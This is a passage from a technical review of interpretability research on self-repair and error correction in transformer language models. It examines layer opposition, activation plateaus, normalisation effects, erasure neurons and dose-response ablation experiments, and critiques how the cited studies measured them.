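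### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

They ran each model on about 100,000 tokens of text, recorded the vector that each layer added to the residual stream, and took the cosine between the vectors of each pair of layers. For adjacent layers, the cosine averaged about −0.2 and reached −0.4 in some pairs. For layers further apart, it was mostly zero or positive, as it would be for every pair if layers only added new content or reinforced what was there.

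This happened in five of the seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. MLP layers do most of the reversing, and their outputs oppose both the preceding MLP output and the preceding attention output. The outputs of attention layers tend to point in similar directions.

A cosine of −0.2 means that only 4 per cent of the squared length of a layer's output lies along the line of the previous layer's output. But a cosine of −0.2 is far from what chance would produce. Patrawala and colleagues count any cosine below −0.1 as a correction and compare that cutoff with two null models. In the first, the two outputs are independent random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, the width of Llama 3.1 8B. Their cosine has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016, so the cutoff is more than six standard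 deviations below zero.

That null is lenient, because layers do not write equally in all directions. The second null pairs a layer's output on one token with the next layer's output on a different token. These mismatched cosines have a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, so the cutoff is about three standard deviations from the mean. If one layer always wrote the same vector and the next always wrote its opposite, mismatched tokens would give strongly negative cosines too. The opposition therefore depends on what the first layer wrote for that token.

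Models learn this behaviour during pretraining. OLMo 7B had no consistent opposition 5 per cent of the way through training. It appeared in the middle layers by 21 per cent, after about half a trillion tokens, and then strengthened and spread. Two OLMo 2 models developed it in the same way. These checkpoints could also be tested for self-repair, which the study did not do. If self-repair is already present at 5 per cent of training, it cannot depend on adjacent layers opposing each other.

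The number of corrections also varies with the token. In text generated by Llama 3.1 8B, a line break received an average of 12.4 corrections across the model's layers, and the word "sustainability" received 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation ranked high, and tokens received roughly one more correction for each additional 1,000 tokens of preceding text. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers correct more where a token's meaning depends on its context. The ranking of individual tokens is less reliable than it appears, because "Jul", "Today" and "user" each occurred exactly 100 times with no variation in the number of corrections. They presumably come from a header that was identical in all 100 documents, so each should count as a single observation.

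### Scaling a layer from removal to doubling

Two layers could write opposite vectors because both respond to something earlier. To test for a direct connection, Patrawala and colleagues changed how much of one layer's output reached the next. Let $a$ be what the first layer wrote, $h$ the stream that the next layer receives in the clean run, and $F$ the next layer's function. They computed

$$F(h + \alpha a)$$

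for values of $\alpha$ from −1, which removes the first layer's output, to 1, which doubles it. They then took the cosine between the result and $a$. The more of $a$ the next layer received, the more it wrote against $a$, in a nearly linear relation. Above an $\alpha$ of about 2 the opposition began to weaken.

When they removed $a$ altogether, the cosine became positive, most strongly in earlier layers. The next layer now wrote some of the missing content itself. A variant of the gap-closing toy model shows why this matters. Suppose the logit starts at zero, the target is still 10, and each layer closes 120 per cent of the gap instead of 30. The first layer adds 12 and overshoots, and the second takes 2.4 back off. Compare this with a second layer that simply subtracts a fifth of whatever the first one wrote. The two behave identically in the clean run, but not when the first layer's output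 changes:

| Share of the first layer's output that reaches the second | Second layer closes 120% of the gap | Second layer subtracts a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| none | +12.0 | 0 |
| half | +4.8 | −1.2 |
| all | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| double | −16.8 | −4.8 |

Both versions oppose the first layer more as that layer's output grows, but only the gap-closing layer changes sign when the first layer is removed. The real layers changed sign, which is good evidence for claim (c), that a layer's update depends on what remains to be done. Opposition between neighbouring layers is also compatible with refinement, because layers that overshoot and then trim the excess would produce the same pattern.

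Removing a layer's whole output puts the model in a state that never occurs in training, and Patrawala and colleagues allow that the compensation may come from a self-repair mechanism unrelated to the corrections in the clean run. A cosine doesn't measure how much the next layer restored. Zero ablation also removes the constant part of $a$, which may be all that the next layer restores. Repeating the mismatched-token comparison with $a$ removed would test this last possibility.

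They also considered whether layers overshoot because they lack information about the stream's length, but this is not the full cause. Each attention or MLP layer normally reads a normalised copy of the stream, which doesn't show how long the stream is or how large the layer's contribution ought to be. The layer might therefore write too much, and the next layer would trim the excess. But the opposition persists in Gemma 2, which normalises the outputs of these layers as well as their inputs, and in OLMo 2, which normalises the outputs instead of the inputs.

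### Some directions reset, others reinforced

The next layer could be shrinking everything the previous layer wrote by the same proportion, or removing some parts and keeping others. The layer's Jacobian $J$ can distinguish these. A layer's response opposes a small change $\delta$ in its input when $\delta\cdot J\delta$ is negative, and only the symmetric part of $J$, $\tfrac12(J+J^\top)$, affects that product. Patrawala and colleagues therefore picked the 50 eigenvectors of the symmetric part that carried most of $a$. They did this for 50 cases in which the next layer opposed $a$ and 50 in which it did not.

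The eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5 where there was opposition, and around zero where there was none. Uniform trimming would have produced a single cluster somewhat below zero, so the next layer corrects selectively, cancelling what it receives in some directions and strengthening it in others.

The fifty directions account for only a little over 15 per cent of the variance of $a$, so this analysis leaves out most of the layer's output. The next layer may also be moving information from one direction to another rather than erasing it.

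Patrawala and colleagues interpret the pattern as "propose and reject", in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next, whose attention heads bring in more context, removes the ones that do not fit. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million" as the scale of the number, and the next layer would remove the wrong ones. They say they did not test this interpretation.

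The Jacobian cannot confirm it either. An eigenvalue of −1 means that the value along a direction after the next layer no longer depends on what the previous layer wrote there. This is gap-closing with a fraction of exactly 1, where the layer sets the value to its own target. If the target is zero, the layer has rejected the previous layer's proposal, but if it is any other number, the layer has made a new estimate, which is much closer to refinement. The positive cosine after removal suggests that the target is often not zero, since a layer that only rejected proposals would write nothing when there was no proposal.

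After an ablation, the two clusters of eigenvalues have opposite effects. Along a direction with eigenvalue −1, the next layer fully compensates for the missing layer's output. Along a direction with eigenvalue 0.5, the next layer would have strengthened that output, so the missing amount grows by half. A single layer can therefore repair one part of the damage and worsen another, and the effect on a token's logit depends on which directions raise that logit.

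### How much of this is refinement?

Proposing and rejecting features is iterative inference in a loose sense, because the representation improves as context comes in. But it differs in important ways from the refinement that could explain self-repair. The next layer does almost all of the correcting, whereas the compensation that McGrath and colleagues saw after ablating the attention layer at depth 18 came partly from the attention layer at depth 20. Most of the correction also happens in the first two-thirds of the model, where the layers seem to be working more on features than on predicting the next token. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B respond little to one another, which fits with corrections fading out at that depth.

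Patrawala and colleagues themselves point out another oddity in this pattern. It could make sense for a model to erase information that is useful only for a while, but any later layer could erase it, after several others had used it. If the next layer erases it, only that layer can read it. Under steady refinement, we would expect most of a layer's output to survive.

Adjacent layers writing against each other cannot be the general cause of self-repair, because GPT-2 lacks this pattern and researchers first found backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 and Phi lack the pattern because both architectures include dropout. Wang and colleagues had proposed that dropout led GPT-2 to compensate for missing heads. If both suggestions are right, dropout encourages compensation for missing heads but discourages correction between adjacent layers.

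But GPT-2's layers may correct errors even if their updates don't point in opposite directions. In the original gap-closing toy model, successive updates all point the same way, with a cosine of 1, yet each layer reduces any deviation it receives. The cosine turns negative only when layers overshoot. Testing whether GPT-2 corrects deviations requires disturbing its residual stream and measuring whether later layers shrink the disturbance.

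### Plateaus around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, took the residual stream early in GPT-2 Small at the last token of a ten-token text and rotated it towards a random direction, keeping its length fixed. They measured the effect as the KL divergence between the new output and the original one. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. The output changed much sooner when they started from a random vector instead of a real activation. They call the flat region an activation plateau and warn that it could have a trivial explanation, such as models behaving strangely on input unlike anything they were trained on.

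Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found no plateaus in randomly initialised models, and the boundaries between stable regions became sharper with more training and in larger models. Moving from one prompt's activation to another's usually crossed a single boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of gates inside the MLP layers switched sign along the way. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from features found in real ones, but these did not have plateaus like those around real activations.

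In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the layers responsible for the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They took two texts that differed only in the last token, moved the early activation in small steps from one to the other, and recorded the activations at every later layer. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the boundary between them a little steeper. Freezing the MLP outputs eliminated the plateaus, while freezing the attention outputs made little difference. A version of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm had nearly the same plateaus, so LayerNorm is not needed to produce them.

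A gradual effect spread over many layers is what refinement predicts, and here it occurs in a GPT-2 model. Unfortunately, the measure cannot show that any layer removed the deviation. If $x$ is the altered stream and $A$ and $B$ are the two clean ones, Shinkle and Heimersheim plot

$$d = \frac{\lVert x-A\rVert}{\lVert x-A\rVert+\lVert x-B\rVert}.$$

Suppose $x$ is 1 unit from $A$ and 9 from $B$, so $d$ is 0.1. If later layers push the two clean streams apart until $x$ is 99 units from $B$, $d$ falls to 0.01 even though $x$ is still 1 unit from $A$. The other measurements fit this reading, since the MLP layers were most sensitive at the boundary and least sensitive on the plateaus, and a layer that hardly responds to a deviation leaves it in the stream. Plotting $\lVert x-A\rVert$ by itself would show whether the deviation shrinks.

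The results from GPT-2 Small have a related weakness. The norm of the residual stream usually grows through the model, so a deviation of constant size becomes a smaller part of the stream and has less effect after the final normalisation, even if no layer corrects it. This dilution does not obviously explain why random starting points lack the plateau seen with real activations, so that difference is better evidence that trained layers treat real activations differently.

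### Do models correct some directions more than others?

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested a more specific prediction. In theory, a model that stores and computes with more features than it has dimensions needs to suppress noise while letting real features through. It should therefore be more sensitive to a change along a feature's direction than to a change of the same size along a mixture of directions.

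They rotated the stream at layer 2 towards a chosen direction and measured how far the stream near the end of the model had moved from the clean run. The plateau breaks at the angle where this distance first exceeds a threshold. They found this angle for two directions separately and then for mixtures of the two. Let $u$ and $v$ be the amounts of the two directions present when a mixture breaks the plateau, each divided by the amount that breaks it alone. They fitted the exponent $p$ in

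$$u^p + v^p = 1 .$$

If only the overall size of the disturbance matters, the points lie on a circle and $p$ is 2. If $p$ is larger, mixtures need a larger disturbance than pure directions, by a factor of $2^{1/2-1/p}$ for an even mixture.

Their best candidates for features were contrastive directions, found by averaging the difference in activations between paired texts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They also tried directions from a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to split activations into many features, few of them active at once) and directions found by searching for the largest downstream effect. The median exponents in Gemma-2-9B were as follows:

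| Type of direction | Median $p$ | Extra push an even mixture needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Largest downstream effect | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Directions of greatest variance | 1.97 | −0.5% |

Contrastive directions also gave exponents above 2 in five other models, and the exponent in Gemma fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the contrastive ones. The comparison with differences between random texts is the most convincing, because those directions are constructed in the same way and lack only a shared concept. The effect is small, however, as the extra size a mixture needs to break the plateau is less than 5 per cent. The true effect may be larger if the candidate directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network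 with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and it dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions were moderately misaligned.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might reflect general robustness and not error correction. Even if plateaus do reflect error correction, it would not explain self-repair well. A name mover head writes a meaningful feature, the name, so removing the head changes the stream along a feature direction, and this kind of correction suppresses such changes least. It would protect the model against noise more than it would restore a missing answer.

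### Vectors that fade and activations that drift

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added a vector for a concept, such as "recursion", to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at the positions of one sentence. They then compared the stream in later layers with the stream from a run without the added vector. The cosine between the two returned towards 1, and the part of the difference along the added vector decayed roughly exponentially.

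The cosine is weak evidence because it would rise through dilution alone. If the stream has length 10 and the injected vector is perpendicular to it with length 5, the cosine is 0.89. Once the stream has grown to length 100, the cosine is above 0.99 even if no layer has changed the injected vector. The decay along the injected direction is better evidence, because there would be no decay if later layers ignored the vector. We would also expect the decay to be exponential if each layer closed a fixed share of the remaining gap. But the layers may have moved the disturbance into other directions, which could be checked by measuring the length of the whole difference between the disturbed and undisturbed streams.

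The disturbance left clear traces elsewhere. When Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one, it chose correctly up to 88 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. In another test, an injection at the first layer moved the logits about 3.2 towards "yes" and away from "no", even on a question like whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Attention heads had evidently carried the effect to later positions before it faded at the original ones, so the output may not recover even when the stream recovers at one position.

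Activations can also settle somewhere other than where they started. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) inserted synthetic activations into three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Real activations grow moderately in length from layer to layer, but synthetic ones with similar statistics often shrank at first. After more layers, their growth approached the normal rate. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was moving them into regions where real activations lie, though similar growth is only indirect evidence of similar location.

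They describe these regions as basins that attract nearby activations, and found separate basins for different behaviours. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they pushed the first token of the reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and later tokens stayed in that basin without further pushing. If later layers were correcting anything here, they were making the model's state consistent with a mistaken refusal.

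### Returning to the clean run or moving towards the right answer

These studies use "error correction" to mean a return to some normal state. The iterative inference hypothesis, as Rushing and Nanda state it, concerns movement towards the true next token. The two usually imply the same behaviour in later layers when the clean run predicts the right token, but different behaviour when it predicts the wrong one.

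Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" in the clean run. Ablating a head that had been promoting "Sydney" makes "Canberra" more likely. If later layers return the stream to its clean state, they will push "Sydney" back up, but if they improve the prediction, they will leave the gain for "Canberra" in place or add to it.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | What it measures |
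|---|---|---|
| Scaling a layer's output (Patrawala and colleagues) | the next layer's output with what the scaled layer wrote | return to the clean state, over one layer |
| Plateaus in GPT-2 Small (Heimersheim and Mendel) | the output with the clean output | return to the clean output |
| Plateaus in GPT-2 Large (Shinkle and Heimersheim) | the stream with two clean streams | return to the nearer clean state |
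| Mixtures of directions (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim) | the late stream with the clean one | return to the clean state |
| Injected vectors (Hahami and colleagues) | the stream with the clean one at the same position | return to the clean state |
| Synthetic activations (Finlayson and colleagues) | growth in length with that of real activations | approach to some normal state, as there is no clean run |

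None of these experiments scored predictions against the correct next token, so none can show that layers move towards it. The shortfall after an ablation is likewise defined relative to the clean run, so a layer that compensates for it may be restoring a wrong answer.

Some removal experiments bear on whether the remaining layers return the model to its clean run or move it towards the correct token. When Štefánik and colleagues deleted layers that spoiled correct results in arithmetic, the models usually did better, so the remaining layers had not fully restored the old errors. Rushing and Nanda found tokens on which the correct logit ended up higher after a helpful head was removed than before. Movement towards the correct token could produce that increase, but a simple return to the clean run could not.

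A cleaner test would ablate only heads that make the correct token less likely. Removing such a head improves the prediction at first. Later layers should then cancel part of the improvement if they return the stream to its clean state, but not if they refine the prediction towards the true token.

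## Was the compensation there before anything was removed?

A model can compensate for an ablation without refining its prediction. The final normalisation may scale up what remains in the residual stream after the ablation. Or later components may already have been counteracting the ablated component's output, so they have less to counteract once it is removed. Either effect gives a positive self-repair score even if no layer responds to the remaining error in the prediction.

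### Repair by the final normalisation

Suppose we ablate a head that has no other component after it, so only the final normalisation can respond. The stream changes from $r$ to $r+\Delta C$, and the normalisation divides by $\sigma'$ instead of $\sigma$. The correct token's logit becomes

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{w_t\cdot(r+\Delta C)}{\sigma'} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\big(\text{logit}+\Delta\text{DE}\big).$$

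Subtracting the original logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Self-repair is this change minus $\Delta\text{DE}$, which simplifies to

$$\text{self-repair} = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\Big)\big(\text{logit}+\Delta\text{DE}\big).$$

For example, suppose the correct token's logit is 12, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation shrinks the stream so that $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. Multiplying the remaining 11.5 by this ratio gives 11.73, so the logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5. Self-repair is 0.23, or 46 per cent of the direct effect, although no other component has changed its output.

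The size of this repair depends on the remaining logit and hardly at all on what the head contributed. With the same ratio of 1.02, 10 per cent of a head's direct effect would be repaired if that effect were 2.0, but 118 per cent if it were 0.2, which would leave the correct token with a higher logit than before. Normalisation can therefore produce the overshoot and some of the scatter that the gap-closing toy model cannot. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only normalisation can cause repair, zero-ablating one head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token.

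Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream shrinks because components that promote the same token tend to write in similar directions. Removing one shortens the stream, and a replacement output from an unrelated text is unlikely to lengthen it again. They checked this on another last-layer head of the same model, using the 2 per cent of tokens on which that head had the largest direct effect. The scale fell on 91 per cent of these tokens under resample ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation and 100 per cent under zero ablation.

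This repair multiplies every centred logit by the same factor, which makes the model more confident but leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged. If an ablation drops the correct token below a rival, normalisation can't bring it back to the top. For a related reason, *Through the Looking Glass* recommends measuring damage by the predicted token's lead over its strongest rival. In GPT-2, measuring damage by the raw logit made the ratio of actual to predicted damage negative. Rescaling changes the size of the lead but not its sign.

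It is hard to say how much self-repair comes from normalisation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. They took the tokens on which each head had its largest direct effects, divided the repair from normalisation by the direct effect on each token, and capped the result between 0 and 100 per cent. Capping can change the average substantially, for example from 60 to 37 per cent for three tokens with shares of −80, 10 and 250 per cent. Rushing and Nanda note that the figure could instead mean that normalisation restored more than the whole direct effect in 30 per cent of cases, and they treat it as a rough sign that the mechanism matters.

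The figure is also a share of the direct effect, although their introduction describes it as a share of the self-repair. If a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and later changes restore 0.5, a contribution of 0.3 from normalisation is 30 per cent of the direct effect but 60 per cent of the repair. So normalisation may account for more of the measured repair than estimated. It can't account for all the repair, because the backup heads in GPT-2 Small still responded when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed.

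### Later components that write against earlier ones

After an ablation in Chinchilla, many MLP layers lowered the answer's logit less than before. Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons that cause this kind of change. In their example, an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Ablating the early component removes both terms, so self-repair is $0.7x$. They call the later component's behaviour erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure.

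Erasure requires a causal link between the two components. If both respond to something earlier in the model, they may write in opposite directions, but ablating the first will not change the second.

To find erasing neurons, Rushing and Nanda ablated head 11 in layer 10 of Pythia-160M and kept the tokens on which the final MLP layer repaired the most. On each token, they picked the neuron whose direct effect rose the most. On most tokens, this neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit in the clean run and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole had usually been raising that logit, so its total output would not have revealed the erasure. However, picking the neuron whose effect rose the most out of 3,072 favours neurons whose effect started low, which may exaggerate how common erasure is.

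A few neurons can do much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the top neuron restored at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect on over 40 per cent of the tokens tested. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that the repair from a few top neurons often added up to nearly all of the layer's repair. But roughly 40 per cent of the neurons also changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron was an eraser on average.

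The neurons involved also vary between texts. For the head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron ranked among the top ten for self-repair on more than 16 per cent of tokens. Rushing and Nanda think these may be suppression neurons, each acting on its own set of related tokens.

Attention heads can also erase. As Ahmad and colleagues recount, Callum McDougall and colleagues found that head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (L10H7) suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting, and named this copy suppression. L10H7 is one of the two heads that write against the correct name in the task with Mary and John. Removing the name movers weakens the stream's prediction of that name, so L10H7 has less to suppress.

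In a clean run, the contributions against the predicted token are already large. *Through the Looking Glass* adds up the contributions of individual neurons and attention-head channels to that token's logit. Across 18 models, the contributions against the token total a median of seven times the net contribution. At that ratio, a net contribution of 12 would consist of 96 in favour and 84 against.

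Most of this opposition may be unrelated to erasure. It is spread thinly over a very large number of components and doesn't seem to target particular tokens. When two tokens were plausible candidates for the same position, the opposition to the losing token was no different from that to any other token. The study attributes the opposing contributions mainly to the routine carrying and organising of information in the stream. Ablating a head that promotes a token will not change a component that writes against the token, unless that component reads what the head writes.

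The same study zeroed the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest contributions to a prediction in a model with the GPT-2 Small architecture. The predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50 per cent of those components' combined contribution. The study attributes the difference to changes in what the remaining components computed. But it used zero ablation and measured raw logits, so some of the difference probably comes from normalisation.

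### Varying the dose

An ordinary ablation compares a model with and without a component, so it cannot distinguish a backup that switches on when the component fails from a later component that always responds to it in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied a signal's strength in steps. They asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact it asserted. The score was the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's tokens.

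In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the total effect on this score. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. If a core neuron has activation $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, they set it to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a+a'}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(a'-a),$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its clean value and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value. At a dose of 0, the neuron sits halfway between the two and no longer indicates whether the statement is true.

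This scale shows why ordinary ablations are hard to compare. If a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its partner, setting the neuron to zero corresponds to a dose of −2, well beyond swapping in the partner's value. If the partner's activation is 5 instead, the dose is −11. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference texts contain equal numbers of both classes, but for individual pairs it produced doses with magnitudes up to 5.1.

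They then measured how much a later part of the model contributed at each dose. They replaced its activation with the value it would have on the partner statement, whose core received the mirror-image dose, and recorded how much the score fell. A fall means the part had been supporting the right answer. They tested neurons, output channels of attention heads and singular vectors of weight matrices, which they call directions. They had chosen these directions in advance because the output weights promoted or suppressed words such as "true", "wrong" or "illusion".

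Between doses of 1 and −1, a direction's contribution $E$ was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The intercept is what the direction contributes when the core carries no information about the answer. The slope $\gamma$ measures how that contribution changes with the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call the direction a counterweight if $\gamma$ is negative, meaning it contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if $\gamma$ is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on.

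Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the cutoff. These proportions may not hold for directions outside this selection.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The lines explained from 65 per cent of the variance in Mistral to 91 per cent in Llama. Joining the two measured points on either side of each new dose cut the lines' squared error to about a quarter, and a quadratic cut it to about a sixth. The response is therefore smooth and nearly straight, with a small but real curve. It levels off beyond a dose of −1, so the lines don't describe larger interventions.

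They also found that the more closely a direction's input weights aligned with what the core writes, the steeper its slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This suggests that the response depends on fixed connections in the trained network. However, the alignment does not predict the slope's sign, and it predicts the size of a direction's contribution in the clean run about as well as it predicts steepness.

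Ahmad and colleagues conclude from these results that self-repair is the release of opposition that was already present. They describe this as the only explanation for self-repair on their task, but the counterweights they measured restored only 6 to 11 per cent of the lost score in the three models for which they give a figure. In the base versions of those models, before instruction tuning, the counterweights restored 11 to 27 per cent. The base models contained the same counterweights, so instruction tuning did not create them.

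### The name movers again

Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 Small because they had not chosen its components themselves. They treated the two name movers in layer 9 as the core, swapped in activations from sentences with the two names exchanged, and measured the circuit's ten heads in layers 10 and 11. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Heads in earlier layers, which the swap could not affect through the forward pass, had no reliable slope.

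L10H7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope at −0.89, about two and a half times the other six slopes combined. Five of those six belong to backup name movers and one to the name mover in layer 10, so the backups responded in proportion to the core, though weakly.

Two other backups had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The last of the ten heads, L11H10, also writes against the correct name. Its response was curved, but became nearly straight when the researchers included L10H7 in the intervention, so L11H10 had evidently been responding to the core partly through L10H7. A head's slope can therefore depend on how the rest of the model changes as well as on the head itself.

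### What a straight line rules out

If a backup switches on only past some threshold, its response should stay flat as the signal first weakens, then rise. The straight lines are evidence against that kind of backup, including the simplest version of the undone-task signal, in which a mark of completion is either present or absent. They do not rule it out, because each measurement is an average over hundreds of statement pairs. If the threshold varies from pair to pair, many abrupt switches can average out to a gradual slope. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that components with almost no response in the clean range might switch on under ablation, and that their method does not rule this out in other settings.

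We would also expect a straight line from many different mechanisms. Any smooth function is nearly linear for small enough changes in its input, and changing one or two neurons may be a small change. *Through the Looking Glass* reports that, in its main test model, about three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear function of the stream it received. A linear function responds in proportion to any change in its input, whether or not the response helps the prediction.

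Ahmad and colleagues do not compare their law with iterative inference, but the gap-closing toy model obeys it. If we let a varying share of the sixth layer's output reach the seventh, the seventh layer's output changes along a straight line with a negative slope. A layer that does nothing except erase 30 per cent of what the sixth layer wrote has the same slope:

| Share of the sixth layer's output that remains | Seventh layer closes 30% of the gap | Seventh layer erases 30% |
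|---|---|---|
| all | +0.35 | −0.15 |
| half | +0.43 | −0.08 |
| none | +0.50 | 0 |

Both layers put back 0.15 when the sixth layer's output is removed, and both are counterweights by the sign of the slope. They differ in the clean run, where the refining layer pushes toward the answer because the prediction is still short of its target, while the erasing layer pushes against the answer. To test for refinement, we therefore need to measure a direction's contribution in the clean run as well as its slope.

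The fitted lines give both. The first four rows below are the directions that Ahmad and colleagues feature for each model, and the last two are further counterweights from Mistral. Each number is the contribution to the score in favour of the right answer:

| Direction | Clean run (dose 1) | Signal removed (dose 0) | Full swap (dose −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, neuron 8972 in layer 23 | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
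| Gemma, neuron 7088 in layer 38 | −0.85 | −0.20 | +0.46 |
| Qwen, neuron 13033 in layer 27 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral, neuron 8773 in layer 31 | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.00 |
| Mistral, singular vector in head 20 of layer 22 | +0.22 | +0.30 | +0.39 |
| Mistral, neuron 8705 in layer 29 | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.30 |

The four featured directions opposed the right answer in the clean run and still opposed it when the core's signal was gone. Most of the other counterweights also opposed it in the clean run. We would expect this pattern from standing opposition, whereas a refining layer would not oppose the right answer while the prediction was still short of its target.

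If earlier layers overshot, a refining layer could oppose the answer to trim the excess, but it should stop once the prediction has fallen to its target. Qwen's neuron kept opposing the answer through a large fall in the score. On true statements, a full swap of the core cut the model's score by about five, to 1.12, and the neuron was still lowering it by 0.38. The model answered all these statements correctly in the clean run, so a layer moving the prediction towards the truth should have been supporting the answer by then.

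Gemma's neuron is harder to interpret. After the full swap it supported the right answer, contributing 0.47 of the remaining 1.55 score on true statements. That fits a layer that trims overshoot and makes up shortfalls, but it also fits a neuron that simply opposes the core, because the swapped core pushes toward the wrong answer. Support at negative doses therefore can't distinguish the two explanations. At a dose of 0, where the core pushes neither way, the neuron still slightly opposed the right answer.

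The two extra directions from Mistral behave like the refining layer in the toy model. They supported the right answer in the clean run and supported it more as the core weakened. About nine of the 52 counterweights show this pattern according to their fitted lines, though most of these contribute close to zero. The lines fit the two Mistral directions less well than they fit the featured ones. The two directions are therefore weak evidence for refinement, but they show that a negative slope does not always mean standing opposition.

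This distinction matters more in GPT-2 Small. L10H7 opposes the correct name in the clean run, so its large response is good evidence for standing opposition. By contrast, Gong and colleagues found that the backup name movers, as a group, already supported the correct name before any ablation. Their negative slopes are compatible with refinement, even though Ahmad and colleagues classify them together with L10H7. Both kinds of response seem to occur in the same circuit.

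The relays are compatible with refinement too. A refining layer needs evidence for its target, and if the core supplies that evidence, weakening the core will make the layer contribute less. But a layer in an ordinary dedicated circuit would also contribute less, so the 16 relays do not favour either account.

### Why the two estimates for normalisation differ

Ahmad and colleagues calculate that normalisation explains at most 4.5 per cent of the change in their featured directions. This figure concerns the change in a single later direction's contribution, whereas the estimate of around 30 per cent compares the change in the whole logit with a head's direct effect, so the two need not conflict.

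Suppose normalisation enlarges everything by 2 per cent. A logit of 12 gains 0.24, which would offset much of the loss from removing a small head, so normalisation could account for a large part of the repair to the logit. A later direction that contributed −0.5 now contributes −0.51. Multiplying by a positive factor cannot change the sign of a contribution, so normalisation cannot explain why a direction changed sign.

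The interventions also differ. Deleting a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, whereas swapping the core's activation replaces one output with another, and extreme doses write more than was there before. Ahmad and colleagues measured the final stream on 50 pairs for each of three models and found that it sometimes became longer. In Qwen, at the most extreme dose, normalisation shrank every contribution by 11 per cent on true statements. The figure of 4.5 per cent comes from that same dose. At a full swap, normalisation explained at most 0.6 per cent of the change. They say that their check does not carry over to deletion, for which they recommend holding the normalisation fixed.

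### States that no text would produce

After finding that normalisation causes some self-repair, Rushing and Nanda worried that other self-repair might also be an artefact of ablation, which can produce internal activations that no text would produce and that the model was not trained to handle. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation fixed, or changing only particular connections between components instead of a component's whole output.

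The dose experiments partly address this worry. Between doses of 1 and −1, each core neuron stays between two values it takes on real statements, and the counterweights respond within that range. The combination is still artificial, because the rest of the model is processing a different statement. Ahmad and colleagues also disturbed the models with a trained perturbation unrelated to the swap. Of 31 directions that opposed the right answer or did almost nothing in the clean run, 15 supported it on both true and false statements under the swap, under the perturbation and under both together. They tested another 12 only with the swap. The response isn't limited to one way of disturbing the model, but the trained perturbation is also an unnatural input.

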